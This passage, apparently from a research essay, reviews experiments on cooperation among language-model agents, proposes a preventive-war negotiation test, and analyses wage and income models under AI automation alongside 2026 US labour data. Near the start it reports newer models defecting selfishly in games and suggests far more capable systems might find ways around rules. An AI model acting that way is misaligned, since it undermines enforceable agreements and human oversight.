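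Language models show a similar split. The larger models preserved the lake better in GovSim, where the group had to see that it would gain from restraint. But when Tewolde and colleagues tested models in four games without contracts, the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of them, while the newer models almost never did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) links this kind of selfishness to models that reason at length before answering. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash was just as selfish with its reasoning turned off.

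More capable models may simply be better at finding what the rules reward, whether that is defecting or signing contracts. The energy experiment fits this explanation less well, because more reasoning cut the Gemini agents' average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference for the GPT or Grok agents.

Capability alone doesn't seem to make AI agents cooperate, but it doesn't prevent them from cooperating either. The experiments offer some support for the view that AI systems will keep the peace through law, provided somebody can enforce it. They provide little evidence about systems far more capable than people, which might find ways around the rules.

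### A direct test of the theory

None of these experiments tests the commitment problem when one side is growing stronger, which is the form that matters most for war. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) offers a useful starting point. Each agent proposes an action and then decides whether to accept everyone's proposals. If all accept, the game carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action. The paper proves that this makes mutual cooperation a stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

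Researchers could add weapons and a shift in power by having agents play the two-round game from the theory of preventive war, in which agent A can attack before agent B grows stronger. The agents would have 100 units to divide in each round. B's chance of winning a war would rise from 20% to 50% in half the games and to 90% in the other half. The researchers would also vary whether the agents can make binding deals about the second round.

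Rational agents that care only about their own units should fight only when B's chance will rise to 90% and deals don't bind. Halving the number of units should make no difference. If agents fought more over 50 units than over 100, scarcity would have an effect that the basic theory leaves out. If they fought in every version, the prompt or the training would be a more likely cause, and researchers could reword the prompt to find out which. They could test the information problem by hiding B's strength from A in some games. Each version would need dozens of runs, with both weaker and stronger models.

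In such experiments, the software forces agents to keep their promises. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a more realistic setting, a marketplace with sanctions, a judicial system and AI attackers that try to exploit it. A test of peace between people and AI should go further and let the stronger side break a contract if it accepts a penalty. Researchers could then reduce the penalty until the agreements collapsed.

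## Whether people can keep income and influence when AI does the work

Even if AI systems keep the peace, people will still need an income. Most adults now live on wages, their own or a relative's. Writers who expect people to become obsolete make two claims. The economic claim is that wages will stop covering the cost of living, and the political claim is that governments will then have little reason to make up the difference. A well-known principle of economics seems to contradict the first claim.

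### What comparative advantage promises

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 machine parts or answer 20 letters, while a person can design one part or answer two letters. The AI is a hundred times as fast at design but only ten times as fast at letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the AI could design five parts, while the person could design only half a part in the time they take to answer one.

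In an eight-hour day, the person answers 16 letters, and the owner gives her 32 parts in exchange. If she had designed parts herself, she would have eight, so she gains 24. The letters would have taken the AI 48 minutes, in which it can design 80 parts, so the owner gains 48.

The person will find work, but she may not be able to live on it. An hour of her work saves six minutes of AI time, so nobody will pay her more than those six minutes cost. If AI time costs $50 an hour, she can earn up to $5 an hour, or $40 a day, which is enough if she needs $30 a day to live. If more data centres bring the price of AI time down to $5 an hour, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour, or $4 a day. Both sides still benefit from the trade, but she earns much less than the $30 a day she needs.

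Cheaper AI would make many other things cheaper, so her $4 might buy more than it does today, unless AI companies bid up the price of land and food.

Simple examples of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers on each side. AI time is then scarce, and people get the jobs that AI has no time for. But companies can keep adding chips and copies of the AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also points out that trade does not always make both sides specialise. When one country is much larger than its partner, it produces both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. In his model, AI eventually becomes the large country.

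### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as AI becomes able to do more work. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity level that rises over time. The economy needs all kinds of tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Automating some tasks therefore makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, until there are too few of them to keep everyone busy.

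A simplified version shows how this works. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines and computing power) and L the amount of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, output is:

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

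The wage is the amount one more unit of labour would add to output, and the table sets L at 1. The formula holds until *a* reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage equals what a unit of capital earns.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital | Labour's share of income with 9 units |
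|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 | 99% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as machines replace people. At 75% automation, tripling the capital quadruples the wage, so workers can do well as long as investment keeps ahead of automation. Once machines can do everything, more capital no longer raises wages.

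Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a steady fraction of tasks each period but never all of them, and wages rise forever. Output grows by about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long series of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but recover once investment catches up.

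Future wages depend mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. Wages can keep rising if there is no maximum and enough very complex tasks remain. The human brain's finite computing power is a reason to expect a maximum, but nobody knows how far away it is.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

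Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that AI can do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live entertainment probably isn't. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost, so that cost limits their wages, as it does the letter writer's.

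If H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work and Q is the computing power of all machines, then in the long run:

labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

Restrepo cites estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so eight billion people together perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. He estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. If their power doubled every year, it would match the lower figure in about 13 years and the higher one in about 23. Once it did, labour's share of income could be at most half, and seven years later it would be below 1%. These dates are only illustrative, since a job may take much more or much less computing than a brain uses.

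Workers' share of income can shrink without their wages falling. Restrepo proves that people's total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI or computing. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, work as people did before, and produce more than they were earning outside it.

Restrepo's minimum is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse. In the table, wages fall from 4 to 1, which is also what people earned before any automation. Today's workers already benefit from much automation, so their wages could fall a long way without going below Restrepo's minimum. That minimum applies to all wages combined, so some workers could lose heavily while others gained.

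A zone without AI would also need land and energy. If AI companies had outbid it for both, its workers could not go back to their old way of life. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that combined wages and rents would still rise. That rise would benefit people who own land but not their tenants. Korinek and Suh find that a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral, could stop growth and make the fall in wages worse.

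In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines a harsher labour market, in which companies scan human brains and run the copies, which he calls ems, as software. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy, which is too little to pay for a person's food and housing. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, which would make people with even modest investments rich, but people with no savings and no one to support them could starve.

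In all three models, wages are tied to the cost of a machine that can do the same work, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh are the most hopeful about wages in scenarios where some tasks always need people. The lower limit on wages in Restrepo's model depends on labour and computing being the only scarce resources. Hanson's model produces very low wages because it assumes that workers can multiply far faster than human populations do.

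### Living on capital

If the owners of the machines get nearly all the income, people could live well by owning some of the machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. AI then makes the economy ten times larger and cuts the workers' share to 5%, so workers get 50 units and owners get 950. A public fund that owned a tenth of the capital would receive 95 units a year, more than the 60 that workers earned before.

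But many people own little or nothing, and most of them can save only while they have wages. Once wages have fallen, they have no obvious way to acquire capital. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a "locked-in ruling caste". Today a talented person from a poor family can sometimes work her way up, but in that society her family's wealth when AI arrived could permanently decide her place. Small owners who lived on their dividends would also fall behind larger ones who reinvested theirs.

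Ownership also depends on someone enforcing it. A government could seize shares, tax them heavily or let a powerful company ignore small shareholders. Guive Assadi argues that theft frightens every other owner. That fear gives shareholders some protection, but less if no other owner identifies with the victims.

### The intelligence curse

Public transfers, such as a basic income, could support people who own nothing. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies may lose their reasons to provide that support. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of states that rely on income from natural resources to do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies.

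Suppose a government has 100 units to invest. Schools would bring in 150 units of extra tax over the years and a data centre 120, so a government that cared only about revenue would build schools. If AI could do the graduates' future jobs, the schools might bring in only 20 units, and the same government would build the data centre. It could neglect its citizens in this way without disliking them, which is one way gradual disempowerment could start.

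The comparison with oil also shows that neglect isn't inevitable. *When capital buys intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where oil revenue hardly reaches ordinary people, with Norway, which spends its oil wealth on social services. But Norway needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and officials, so its example doesn't show what a state would do if it needed none of them.

AI might also leave governments unwilling or unable to help. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both a "despotic" state with much greater surveillance powers and an "absent" state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. A despotic state could afford a basic income but might not want to pay it, while an absent state might want to pay it but be unable to tax the companies with the money.

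Drago and Laine identify an important incentive, but other things also influence governments. Officials have families and moral views, and voters can punish them for cruelty. Supporting people would also become cheap, since 1% to 2% of a vastly larger economy could be enough, as in a peaceful settlement with far stronger AI. That makes generosity easier, but it doesn't give a government that ignores its citizens a reason to start supporting them.

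### Ways to keep an income

Restrepo suggests paying a universal income out of the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. A payment is simpler, but a parliament can cut it in a single vote. If people owned company shares instead, these would be harder to take away, because seizing them would alarm other shareholders. But people in need might sell their shares cheaply. A fund could hold the shares to prevent this, but it would have to decide who casts its votes. People who get only a dividend have no influence over what the company does.

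Governments could also limit automation. In the table's example with 9 units of capital, wages peak at about 4.3 when machines do 68% of the tasks. Stopping there would make wages more than four times as high as under full automation, but output would be about a third lower. Korinek and Suh find the same trade-off in their model, where the share of output lost grows over time. A country that limited automation while its rivals did not could fall behind them.

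People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there is enough of this work, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

Restrepo doubts that people care so much about the human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want a good result, but less so for a football match or a wedding, where customers are paying partly for the people involved. No amount of computing would replace those people, so the ceiling on wages would not apply to them.

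This work could support people only if somebody with an income paid for it. A town whose residents only cut one another's hair would have no money to buy electricity from outside. But if owners in the example spent a tenth of their 950 units on services from people, workers would earn another 95 units. Human services might spread the income from capital widely if the owners of that capital wanted enough of them.

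Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. He proposes using the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, and argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). His plan would preserve more of people's bargaining power with employers than cash payments would, but they would still depend on the government to fund the jobs.

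All these measures would be easiest to win while employers and governments still needed people's work.

### What the 2026 figures show

Recent changes in the US labour market could fit either view. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from companies not hiring. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average. The researchers link the gap to AI only tentatively, because higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

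Any such estimate depends on the trend it assumes. *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimates twice as many missing jobs, even though its author, Levanon, is Burning Glass's chief economist, because he uses growth from 2015 to 2019 and his own group of office industries. For a workforce of 30 million, assuming growth half a percentage point faster a year for seven years adds about a million missing jobs. Levanon argues that if the cause were temporary, the gap between actual employment and the trend would be shrinking, but it is widening. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that output in these industries also kept growing as employment fell. Both points are consistent with AI replacing workers, but neither rules out other reasons why these industries could produce more with fewer people.

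Business use of AI is still limited. In the US, 25.0% of workplaces use it and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to Census figures that Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures aren't comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks. AI had reduced employment in 2% of firms, but reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business.

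Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, but Lichtenberg notes that this leaves out jobs that companies never advertised. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, because blaming AI sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

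More careful comparisons disagree. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no drop in total job postings at firms or in industries that used more AI, but did not look at particular occupations. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that interest-rate policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, but not why hiring fell so fast at the firms most exposed to AI. Brookings describes other research in which postings for exposed jobs began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. AI has probably reduced hiring for some junior office jobs, but the evidence for an effect on total employment is weak.

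### Telling disruption from obsolescence

In a disruption, people who lose their jobs are eventually needed elsewhere in the economy, whereas in obsolescence they are not. Both could begin with companies hiring fewer junior staff, and would differ in what happens to those people over the next five or ten years. White-collar employment began to fall only three and a half years ago, so it is too early to tell from the data which is happening.

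Good news about wages and jobs today would not settle the question either. In the table of wages, pay keeps rising until machines can do half or more of the tasks, even when full automation comes later. AI agents still fail on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so we can't learn from today's economy what happens when they can complete almost all of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions, so a year with few layoffs may only mean that a recession hasn't come yet.

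Several measurements would help more than another count of layoffs.

| What to measure | Sign of disruption | Sign of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of displaced workers after five years | Most earn about what they did before | Each new job pays less than the last |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs | It recovers after each recession | Each recovery ends at a lower level |
| Labour's share of national income | It settles at a new level | It keeps falling as output speeds up |
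| Pay compared with the price of AI that does the same work | Pay holds up as AI gets cheaper | Pay falls with the price of AI |
| New kinds of work | People do most of it | AI does most of it from the start |

Comparing pay with the price of AI would be the most direct test, because the wage ceiling is central to all three models. Researchers could track occupations in which AI reaches human quality at different times and see whether pay starts to follow the price of AI soon afterwards. Workers could move to another occupation if this happened in only one, but they would have nowhere to go if it happened in nearly all of them, including jobs that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

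People could lose influence even as their incomes rise, so influence should be measured separately. Governments publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on people's earnings. Researchers could check whether governments where that share falls fastest also cut spending on schools or become slower to respond to strikes and protests.
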